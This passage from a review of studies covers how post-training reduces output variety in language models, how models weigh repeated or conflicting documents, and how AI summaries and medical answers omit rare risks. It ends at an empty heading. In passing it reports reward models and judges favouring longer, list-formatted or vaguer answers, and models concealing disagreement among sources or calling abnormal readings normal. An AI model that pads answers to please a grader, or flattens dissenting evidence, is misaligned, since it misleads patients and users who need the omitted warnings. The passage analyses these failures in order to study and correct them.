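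That is close to the 60/40 split in the worked example. If two answers started out equally likely and differed only in this way, tuning with β = 0.1 would give the more typical one about 97% of the probability. The researchers also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, and the preferred answer was the more typical one 54 to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence about human taste because they could not match those pairs on correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

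Even among equally correct answers, the more typical ones may have been clearer or better organised, which would have given raters a good reason to prefer them.

A rater comparing two answers could easily miss an omission. For example, the rater may find no false statement in either of two answers about dizziness, though only one mentions stroke. A rater who doesn't know that the warning matters may choose the answer that sounds more familiar. If the rater does know, the warning makes that answer more useful, which could outweigh any bias towards the typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not test warnings, so which effect is stronger remains an open question. Badhe and colleagues add that reward models learn from small datasets dominated by common subjects, which would give them little basis for scoring an unusual warning correctly.

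### When variety falls

Preference tuning is one of several steps that follow pretraining. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, but has the same theoretical optimum as reinforcement learning with one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths and code.

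Two studies measured variety after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did much the same with poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. The table shows the remaining variety as a share of the untuned model's.

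| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% |
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% |

All three models lost more variety in SFT than in DPO, although SFT involves no comparison of answers. DPO roughly halved the considerable variety Tulu still had after SFT, but barely affected Olmo 3 Think, which had less left. The final reinforcement learning stage then changed Olmo's figures by at most five points in either direction.

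The example answers seem to matter as much as the method. The Think version was trained to imitate the reasoning of only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is why it lost so much variety so early. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, then trained on answers from a wider range of sources and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. When the developers skipped both SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning, the models kept 93% of their variety on average.

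Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from wrong answers. An untuned model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum is more varied than a tuned one that always gets it right. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone, on tasks where a program could check them. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained when only correct answers were counted. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing errors. In story writing, a judge model chose the tuned models' stories over the untuned model's more than 97% of the time, though the tuned models' stories were much more similar to one another.

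Turning off the Think model's reasoning step before the answer did not restore variety, and it reduced accuracy on the checkable tasks by 8 to 32%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's learned parameters and isn't caused by reasoning first.

Reinforcement learning can favour common answers even without raters. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses training that rewards only correctness. A correct answer earns a reward only if the model produces it during training. If one correct answer starts with a probability of 30% and another with 1%, then in 16 attempts the model will almost certainly produce the first but has only a 15% chance of producing the second. If the second never appears, it earns no reward, even though it is correct.

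Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) give another reason in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In an idealised model of training, each answer's update is multiplied by its current probability, so the more common of two equally good answers becomes even more likely relative to the other. The penalty for departing from the starting model works against this. Under the formula for preference tuning, two answers with equal rewards should keep the same odds relative to each other as in the starting model.

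### Tuned models can describe distributions they don't sample from

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls.

They then compared three open models with their untuned versions on five such tasks. They measured error as the share of probability in the wrong place, where 0 is a perfect match. Tuning raised the error from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. All three untuned models failed the two tasks that had uneven probabilities across five options.

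Preference tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral model's developers describe its tuning as SFT without RLHF. In OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 before tuning to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Extra training alone didn't cause the problem, since a version of Qwen2.5 that was further pretrained on code, but not trained to follow instructions, sampled slightly better than the original.

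The same models do far better when they describe the whole distribution in one answer. On the artificial tasks, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This is a weak test of knowledge, because the prompt stated the target and the model mostly had to repeat it. A better test used 100 questions from real opinion surveys. GPT-4o's error against the actual results was 0.46 when it played 100 different respondents one at a time and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution directly. The model could report minority opinions that it rarely expressed when answering as an individual.

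When a patient may have a rare but dangerous condition, a model's ability to describe a distribution is more useful than its ability to sample from it. Preference tuning also seems to do less damage to the ability to describe. If 3% of dizzy patients have a stroke, a model that diagnosed stroke in a random three of every 100 conversations would help almost nobody, because each patient needs an answer that mentions the possibility and gives it the right weight.

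Zhang, Yu and colleagues built a prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, on the same idea. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. After DPO, Tulu 3 kept about 67% of the untuned model's variety on the poem task when prompted this way, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, the models gave a wider range of answers, and almost all were still correct.

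Asking a model for probabilities along with its answers may add little. In tests reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), this method did about as well as asking for all the answers alone, or slightly worse. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possibilities without probabilities and 84% with them. Llama 8B covered 89% without them and 90% with them.

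Either prompt might help someone who wants every possible cause of a symptom. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues judge success partly by how closely the answers match frequencies in a pretraining collection. By that standard, a contraindication that few people write about should stay near the bottom of the list, however dangerous it is. A request for variety won't put the serious possibilities first, so a user who needs those has to ask for them.

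### Fine-tuning can also make answers too varied

Training on examples doesn't always make a model too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, and divided this by how often two human answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. They tested four small tuned models on three opinion surveys and programming problems that people had solved.

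Three of the four models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys, so they were too uniform. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and a ratio below 1 means the model's solutions varied more than the human ones. Further SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. In a separate experiment with small models and artificial languages, training on limited data produced both kinds of error.

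This happens because a model with too few examples misestimates the target distribution, which can spread probability too widely or too narrowly. More data corrects both errors. It probably wouldn't have the same effect in preference tuning, because the optimum in the two-answer formula is itself lopsided. With more ratings, the model would estimate the 60/40 split more accurately but still give the favoured answer 98% of the time.

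### Less varied answers can contain more warnings

The studies of variety compare whole answers. When variety falls, a rare item may disappear from the answers or appear in every one. Suppose an untuned model mentions stroke in 30 of 100 short answers about dizziness, and a tuned model gives the same long list of causes every time, with stroke on it. The tuned model's answers have no variety, but its recall rate for stroke has risen from 30% to 100%.

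Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared untuned and tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests, such as advice on managing time. The tuned model's answers to the same question were more alike than the untuned model's, but on the disputed topics they were also about 11 times as long. The untuned model usually argued for yes or no, while the tuned model far more often presented both sides.

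Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that tuning had removed. For each tuned answer to the open-ended requests, they took five untuned answers and asked GPT-4 how helpful each one was and how much of its information the tuned answer covered. Untuned answers with a lot of information that the tuned answer lacked tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones overlapped more with the tuned answer. They conclude that tuning had removed little of value.

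This is the best evidence against assuming that lower variety means missing evidence, but the method could easily overlook a rare danger. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of each untuned answer as a whole, so it would probably rate a rambling answer unhelpful even if the answer contained an important warning. The questions also weren't about safety, and Llama 2 is old and small by current standards.

Preference models, which include reward models and language models used as judges, may push answers towards greater length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. Human annotators also favoured structure. In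 a sample of the data used to train the reward models, they chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

If preference tuning rewards longer answers and lists, it could lead a model to include more possible causes and side effects, including some rare ones. But the longer versions in this experiment mostly added words without adding information. For example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise became a long one about "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". A model could earn the same reward by padding its answer and still leave out a warning about a rare side effect.

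The results on vagueness are more worrying. Using questions about language-processing research, the researchers compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many general ones. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs and chose the vague answer much more often than people did. This preference could favour "seek medical advice if you are worried" over a sentence naming the symptoms that suggest a stroke. The vague advice sounds cautious and would suit almost any medical question, but it tells the patient much less. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse reduced overall disagreement with human judgements from 39.4% to 32.5%.

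### Factual recall before and after tuning

A more direct test is to ask a model for facts before and after tuning. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports such a test, done for a competition in which models list facts without any documents. The questions covered the areas of lakes and other places, the seating capacities of venues, countries' neighbours, the stock exchanges where companies are listed, award winners and the cities where people died. The score combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

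The untuned version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 and the tuned version 0.568, although the researchers gave the tuned one detailed instructions and worked examples. The untuned version did better on all six kinds of fact, by 0.203 for areas but only 0.012 for countries' neighbours. Tuning may do the most harm to obscure facts, since far more people write about national borders than about the size of a remote lake. But areas are also exact numbers and neighbours are names, so the difference between the two results may have nothing to do with rarity.

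In a smaller test on 100 areas, the researchers asked each question 8 to 12 times and measured the share of questions for which the right answer appeared at least once. For Gemma 3 27B, the share fell from 95% before tuning to 69% after it. Giving the tuned model the same unfinished sentence that worked for the untuned one made no real difference, so the style of prompt doesn't explain the gap. The share fell much less for other models, from 82% to 77% for Gemma 2 27B and from 90% to 87% for Mistral Nemo, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how the developers tuned each model.

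"Forgetting", Khalil and Mourad's description of the large drop, may be too strong a word. A tuned model repeats itself more, so a dozen attempts produce fewer distinct answers, and the model may still store a fact that never appears among them. Calderon and colleagues found that large models often fail to recall rare facts they have encoded.

The comparison also covers all the tuning together, so it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. A wrong answer about a lake's area also wouldn't put anyone at risk. None of these before-and-after comparisons tested facts that were both rare and high-stakes, such as contraindications or uncommon emergencies. The Olmo and Tulu developers have published checkpoints from each stage, so researchers could test each one on the same contraindications to see whether the warnings disappear during SFT, during preference tuning, or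 not at all.

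## Experiments with documents supplied in the prompt

Language models can miss evidence even when it is in the prompt. Rayeed and colleagues found that small models often got contraindications wrong even when the supplied passage gave the answer. In experiments with conflicting documents, repeating one source can change a model's answer about as much as adding a new source. Most studies of how models summarise long records find that they omit important details more often than they invent false ones. Researchers have seldom checked whether the omitted details are the rare ones.

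### When the majority should win

A model is sometimes right to reject evidence that most of the documents in its prompt contradict. Suppose a pharmacist has several reports on whether a batch of medicine is contaminated and, before reading them, thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. A specialist laboratory that is right 90% of the time reports contamination. Routine inspectors, who are each right 70% of the time, all report that the batch is safe.

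By Bayes' theorem, each report multiplies the odds of contamination by the probability of that report if the batch is contaminated, divided by its probability if the batch is safe. The laboratory's report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. An all-clear multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With n independent all-clears, the odds are 9 × (0.3/0.7)ⁿ. If the all-clears are copies of one inspection, only the first counts.

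| All-clear reports | Chance of contamination if they are independent | Chance of contamination if they are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 3 | 41% | 79% |
| 6 | 5% | 79% |

Three inspection reports outweigh the laboratory's when they come from independent inspectors rather than being copies of one report. Real documents are often only partly independent, as when several news stories add their own reporting to the same press release.

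The pharmacist may still need to act on the minority report. If using a contaminated batch is ten times as bad as discarding a safe one, the pharmacist should hold the batch back whenever the probability of contamination is above 9.1%. After three independent all-clears the batch is probably safe, but the risk is still above that threshold, and it takes six to bring it below. A model could therefore be right to follow the majority when asked what is true and still give bad advice about what to do.

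A document that doesn't mention contamination should count as weaker evidence against it than one that explicitly reports none. If the writer would probably have left contamination out anyway, the omission hardly changes the odds.

### Copies and independent documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models distinguish copies from independent sources. Naphade collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on contested subjects, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. Four models first answered without documents. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade then gave each model up to ten documents that opposed its answer and recorded whether the answer changed. In one condition the documents came from different web pages, and in the other they were GPT-4o's rewordings of a single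 page.

| Model | Answers changed by different pages | Answers changed by rewordings of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Rewordings of one page changed more answers than different pages did in all four models, but it took fewer different pages to change an answer. Among the answers that changed, Llama needed an average of 1.27 different pages or 1.67 rewordings. With only one or two documents, different pages changed more of Llama's answers, but rewordings changed more as the number of documents grew. This may be partly because the different pages ran out, since the questions had only four or five on each side on average, while GPT-4o could keep producing rewordings. Even so, rewordings add no new evidence, and a rational reader who recognised them would stop updating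 after the first.

When the prompt already contained one page on each side, the effect weakened, and models needed more documents before they changed their answers. In Llama, rewordings lost influence faster than different pages did, but in smaller models rewordings sometimes still had more influence. A single dissenting page therefore seems to reduce the effect of repetition, which is encouraging for cases where only one document contains a warning. Naphade suggests removing duplicates and deliberately retrieving dissenting documents.

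The order of the documents also had a small effect. With one document on each side, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first. Naphade suggests shuffling the documents to reduce this bias.

Asking the models to reason step by step moved the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the request came after they had already answered, so the test is weak evidence about models that think first. Asking a model which document mattered most is also unreliable. Naphade removed each document in turn to find the one with the largest effect on Llama's answer, and Llama identified it on only 26% of questions. (Guessing among nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time.)

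### One official source against two weaker ones

Naphade removed the names of the sources, so the models could not tell a health agency from a hobby website. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, made the source the main variable. They gave 13 open models (3 billion to 72 billion parameters) pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not rely on memory. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values.

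The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they attributed the tables to sources. Models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then strengthened the social media users' side in three ways and measured how far the models' preference shifted from the one-against-one case.

| What stood against the government table | Average shift in preference |
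|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points |

In both conditions with a repeated table, all 13 models switched to the social media version. When one table named both users, they still preferred the government's. Adding a second user shifted preferences about 6 points toward the social media version, while repeating the same user's table shifted them 30, although a rational reader would give the copy no weight.

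The experiment shows that models respond much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. In a search system, a single safety notice may compete with many pages that repeat the same marketing copy, and the model could favor the marketing copy even if it normally trusts the agency that issued the notice. The experiment doesn't settle whether two social media users should outweigh a civil registry, because that depends on how reliable each is.

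Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the repetition effect from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government sources were set against social media. The training used newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to types of source it had not covered.

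The models had to choose between two letters, with no chance to reason or explain. The researchers acknowledge that in a setting this simple, a program could delete the duplicate table. Real duplicates are harder to identify because they differ in wording and may each contain something new. The study also tested only instruction-tuned models, so it can't show whether pretraining or later tuning causes the effect.

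### A single misleading document

A document can also have too much influence when nothing else in the prompt supports it. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly from memory and added a passage edited to support a particular wrong answer. They tested 15 models, including recent commercial ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of trivia questions, the seven commercial models switched to the wrong answer about 10% of the time when the instructions let them rely on their own knowledge, and about 22% of the time when the instructions made the documents the primary source of truth. For four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were about 25% and 37%.

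The instructions therefore affect how much weight a model gives a lone document, but the right instructions are hard to choose in advance. A model that resists a false document might also dismiss a true warning that contradicts what it learned in training. In a separate check on two small models, stricter instructions raised the rate of harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 points. They did not clearly help the models fix answers they had originally got wrong.

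Zhou and colleagues also varied where the false statement appeared in the passage. On average, it misled models most often near the end and least often in the middle, though individual models varied. Naphade found an advantage for whatever came first, but that experiment moved whole documents, so the two results don't directly conflict. Neither supports a general rule about where to put an important warning.

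### Answers that hide disagreement

To test whether models would report a conflict they couldn't resolve, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their questions. Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10% even when the two tables had no sources, which left no basis for choosing between them.

Longer answers are harder to check because a statement supported by one document can still conceal a disagreement among the documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that was asked whether everyone should get vaccinated. It strongly recommended that everyone should, leaving out exceptions in the documents it had retrieved, such as people with severe allergies. A standard factual check would pass this recommendation because some of the documents support it.

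The method splits an answer into separate claims. A language model then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Support for part of a claim counts as support, so every document can count as supporting a claim that recommends vaccination "except for people with certain allergies".

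The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The count score is the share of claims that are conflicted. The ratio score gives each claim the value

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and averages this over the answer. The choice between them matters for outnumbered evidence. Suppose an answer makes a single claim that ten documents support and ten contradict. Its count score is 1 and its ratio score is 0.5. If nineteen documents support the claim and one contradicts it, the count score is still 1, but the ratio score falls to 0.05. The ratio therefore penalises an answer least for ignoring a lone dissenting report, which makes the count the better measure of this failure.

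Liu and colleagues first tested the method's conflict detection on 2,293 claims paired with sets of documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash doing the labelling, the method found 90% of the conflicts and correctly identified 98% of the claims that had none. They examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the reference labels.

They then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contested questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on the main subject of each. One version of the prompt did not mention disagreement, another briefly asked for caution and balance, and a third gave detailed rules on hedging, naming sources and noting conflicts. The table shows the share of conflicted claims.

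| Model | No request for balance | Brief request | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Asking for balance improved scores by less than two percentage points, and the detailed rules made Qwen's score worse. But the score may miss some real improvement. If a report states one source's view in one sentence and the opposing view in the next, the method can count two conflicted claims even though the reader sees both sides.

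Showing the model the detected conflicts was more useful. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, four models answered with ten web documents, then answered again after seeing which claims conflicted. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Telling the models to pay attention to the evidence gave smaller gains. In one failure, a model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and only its import and sale are banned, but it switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative documents said otherwise.

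ConflictScore treats every document as equally reliable and does not distinguish a dispute about a drug's colour from one about whether it is lethal. It also examines only the claims that an answer makes. An answer that never mentions a drug's safety contains no conflicted claims about safety, so it would not be penalised for leaving out the one document that warns of a danger. A method that detects such omissions has to start from the documents and check what the answer lacks.

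### How often summaries leave things out

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements. It also cites *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries contained omissions and 42% contained invented statements. On average, the errors in that study had a low potential for harm.

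An average can conceal a few serious errors, so some studies grade each error by severity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences. They found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese hospital used the same grading but found more inventions than omissions, 19 to one. Reviewers graded the omission, which concerned a stroke patient's other illnesses, as major. One case can't show that omissions are generally worse than inventions. Tests of medical advice give better evidence of the harm from omitted recommendations.

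### Learning what clinicians include

An omission is harder to detect than an invented statement because there is no text to check. Detecting one requires deciding which facts belonged in the summary, then establishing that they are missing. Lin, Welch and colleagues used summaries that clinicians had already written to learn which facts belong.

The researchers used 5,000 hospital admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes. For each sentence, GPT-5-mini judged whether the clinician's own summary stated its content directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. About 6% of sentences were stated directly, 31% reflected indirectly and 64% left out. The researchers then trained a smaller model on these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks all the sentences in the notes, and a language model checks whether the AI-written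 summary covers the top 100. Any of these sentences that the summary doesn't cover are possible omissions.

Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 as clinically meaningful, or 5.64 per summary, and both confirmed 71. All but one of the summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed. When a language model replaced the trained model in judging importance, at least one clinician confirmed only 3.32 omissions per summary.

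This is good evidence that AI-written summaries leave out things clinicians want, though the clinicians disagreed on 70 of the 250 candidate omissions. They also saw a short AI-written explanation with each candidate, which may have influenced them. The review measured precision but not recall, which would have required the clinicians to read the whole record, about 580 sentences per admission.

The researchers also tested simple rules for predicting which sentences clinicians include. One rule, relevant to the experiments with repeated documents, ranked sentences by how often they recurred in the notes. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen included sentence above a randomly chosen excluded one, was 0.506, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trained model scored 0.828. Clinicians apparently pay little attention to repetition when deciding what to include, perhaps because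 they routinely copy text from one note to the next.

OmitEHR doesn't report results separately for rare and common findings, or for serious and minor ones. Because its model learns what clinicians usually include, it may give a low rank to findings that are rare or that clinicians tend to overlook. It might still recognise an unusual finding from the surrounding notes. Testing this would require a set of rare, important findings that experts had marked in advance.

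### Changing a fact to see whether the summary depends on it

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary contains a fact chosen in advance. It changes the fact in the source, leaves the summary as it is, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. In one example, the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. Changing this to "two thirds" should lower the probability of a summary that repeats the original figure more than that of a summary that says only "a large share".

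Let ℓ be the average log-probability that a language model gives to each piece of the summary. The dependence on the fact is:

ℓ(summary, given the original source) − ℓ(summary, given the changed source)

A small difference suggests that the summary omits the fact. The researchers average the result over up to three replacements, because a single one may be unusually easy or hard for the model to detect.

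The method was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact, and the other omitted it or made it vaguer. Across four open models, the AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825. AUROC here is the chance that the method ranks a summary with the fact missing or vaguer above one that includes it. The best comparison method, which looked for the fact in the summary's text, scored 0.640. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it once.

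However, much of the signal came from wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" should make no difference, but it can lower the probability of a summary that uses "simple". When the researchers subtracted the effect of such harmless rewordings, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. A summary that paraphrases a warning could therefore appear to omit it.

Karkehabadi and colleagues break down some results by type of fact. With one replacement per fact, one of the models scored 0.888 on quantities, 0.766 on qualifications and 0.719 on the reasons for decisions. Qualifications are the closest to a contraindication, since they limit when a general statement applies. But each type had at most 24 examples, and the study did not separate facts by rarity or seriousness. Users choose the facts, so they could in principle use the method to check a list of rare dangers.

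### An abnormal reading described as normal

Sometimes a summary covers the right subject but gets the important part wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested daily summaries of data from people with dementia monitored at home. One patient had a systolic blood pressure of 177 mmHg, above the study's limit of 140, but the model wrote that "blood pressure remained within normal limits." In another case the pressure peaked at 188, but the summary gave the peak as 150 and put it at the wrong time of day.

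The researchers used fixed limits for each vital sign to identify the abnormalities in 100 days of data, then counted how many the summaries mentioned. Models that received the raw numbers as text mentioned 0 to 2.1% of them. When the prompt contained averages, extremes and abnormality flags, the same models mentioned 19 to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from graphs, mentioned 46%. Llama 3 8B mentioned none of the abnormalities when it worked from raw numbers, yet GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, gave its summaries 4 out of 5 for clarity.

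The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raw-number method. Its prompt asked for trends and significant spikes but gave no normal ranges, while the other two prompts listed the ranges and asked for a check against them. Only Gemini received graphs, so the study can't separate the benefit of graphs from that of a stronger model. Even the best method, though, left out more than half of the abnormalities. The scoring gives a heart rate just over the limit the same weight as a blood pressure of 188, and it doesn't compare common abnormalities with rare ones.

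### Rare opinions and rare legal events

Two studies of summaries look at rarity. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of public opinion on ten topics, with 300 opinions on each. On every topic, every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) attributes this kind of result to systems that rely on how often a view appears. But a short summary of 300 opinions has to leave something out, and an unusual opinion is often not decision-critical. The first study also identified minority opinions automatically, as those least similar to the rest, so some may have been off topic.

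Legal cases are a better test, because experts can specify in advance what a summary needs. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) asked 12 models to summarise 100 civil rights lawsuits, some with documents as long as several novels. They compared the results with expert summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The prompt described what was on the checklist.

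The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 66.6% precision and 55.3% recall. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall, so they were more likely to leave out a required item than to include a wrong one. All the models did well on simple items such as the filing date, but omissions were especially severe for items that apply to few cases, such as settlements and related lawsuits. A settlement can be decision-critical because it may determine whether someone can still bring a claim.

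The models could often find the missing information when they went through the documents in chunks and extracted the checklist items. Recall was then about 28 points higher on average than in the summaries of the leading models. This suggests that many of the omissions happened while the models were reading a very long prompt or choosing what to write, not because the facts were too hard to understand. The comparison is not quite even, because a list of extracted items can include more than a readable summary.

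GAVEL is the most direct evidence here that models omit rare details more than common ones, but it doesn't isolate rarity as the cause. A filing date is a single value, usually near the top of a document, while a settlement may have many terms spread over several filings. A fairer test would compare rare and common items of similar length, complexity and position. Dou and colleagues also did not grade the items by importance, so omitting a settlement could lower a model's score by no more than omitting a detail irrelevant to any decision.

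## Tests of medical answers for missing risks and diagnoses

Language models leave out many side effects, precautions and diagnoses that medical experts would include, and in several studies they miss the rare ones most often. When given a list of side effects to choose from, models pick out many that they had left out, so their answers often omit information they have. But many of the items they omit from specialist advice are routine. A system designed to question its own first guess also identified unusual diseases far more often than physicians did.

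### Side effects of radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, doctors have to tell patients about possible side effects, including unlikely ones. In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to list these effects for 21 fictional breast cancer patients. They compared the answers with a reference list that a team of oncologists had compiled from consent forms at two academic medical centres. The list marks each effect as common, uncommon, rare or extremely rare.

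When the models had to list the effects themselves, GPT-5.3 had the highest recall, 60%, and a precision of 79%. Gemma 2 9B was about as precise but recalled only 25% of the effects. Llama 3.1 8B recalled 47%, but only 15% of what it listed was correct. Several models included bladder inflammation, a side effect of radiation to the pelvis.

Most models missed rare effects more often than common ones. The table gives recall rates for four of the seven models, averaged over all four prompts.

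| Model | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 82% | 83% | 57% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 79% | 70% | 48% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 57% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 32% | 21% | 20% |

Two of the four prompts supplied a list of possible effects, so these averages probably overstate how many rare effects the models would list unaided.

GPT-5.3 and o4-mini did better on extremely rare effects than on rare ones, which is hard to explain if models just neglect rare events. The reason may be how often each effect appears in text. A very unlikely effect can still be widely discussed, as a second cancer caused by the radiation probably is. Seah and colleagues did not measure how often each effect appears in text, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

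Asking for a longer list did not help. For a patient with 25 effects in the reference, GPT-5.3's average scores correspond to a list of about 19 items, 15 of them correct. When the prompt asked for 20 to 30 items, its precision fell to 58% and its recall was also 58%, which corresponds to about 25 items, 14 or 15 of them correct. The longer list therefore contained more errors and no more correct effects. Gemma's precision fell by 52 percentage points, and its recall rose by three points.

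Supplying the list of possible effects helped much more, raising GPT-5.3's recall to 87% and its precision to 90%. The model could evidently recognise many effects that it had not produced unprompted. But the task was also fairly easy, because 20 to 30 of the 31 effects on the list apply to a typical patient. A model that chose every item would have perfect recall and a precision of at least 65%. A list that also included effects of radiation to other parts of the body would be a better test. Even with the list, many models failed to choose important rare effects such as pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart.

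Small changes to the patient's record also affected the answers. The researchers wrote two versions of each record, one mentioning only "radiation" and the other adding the type or the part of the body treated. Only 53% of the distinct effects that GPT-5.3 listed across the two versions appeared in both lists. Some of this difference is appropriate, because treating the lymph nodes carries extra risks. Still, whether a patient hears about a rare effect may depend partly on how the record is worded.

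The study is good evidence that models omit rare effects, though it covers only 21 patients and one kind of treatment. It is weaker evidence that they omit decision-critical ones, because Seah and colleagues graded how often each effect occurs but not how serious it is. Leaving out a change in the colour of the areola therefore counts as much as leaving out pericarditis.

### Uncertainties about new cancer drugs

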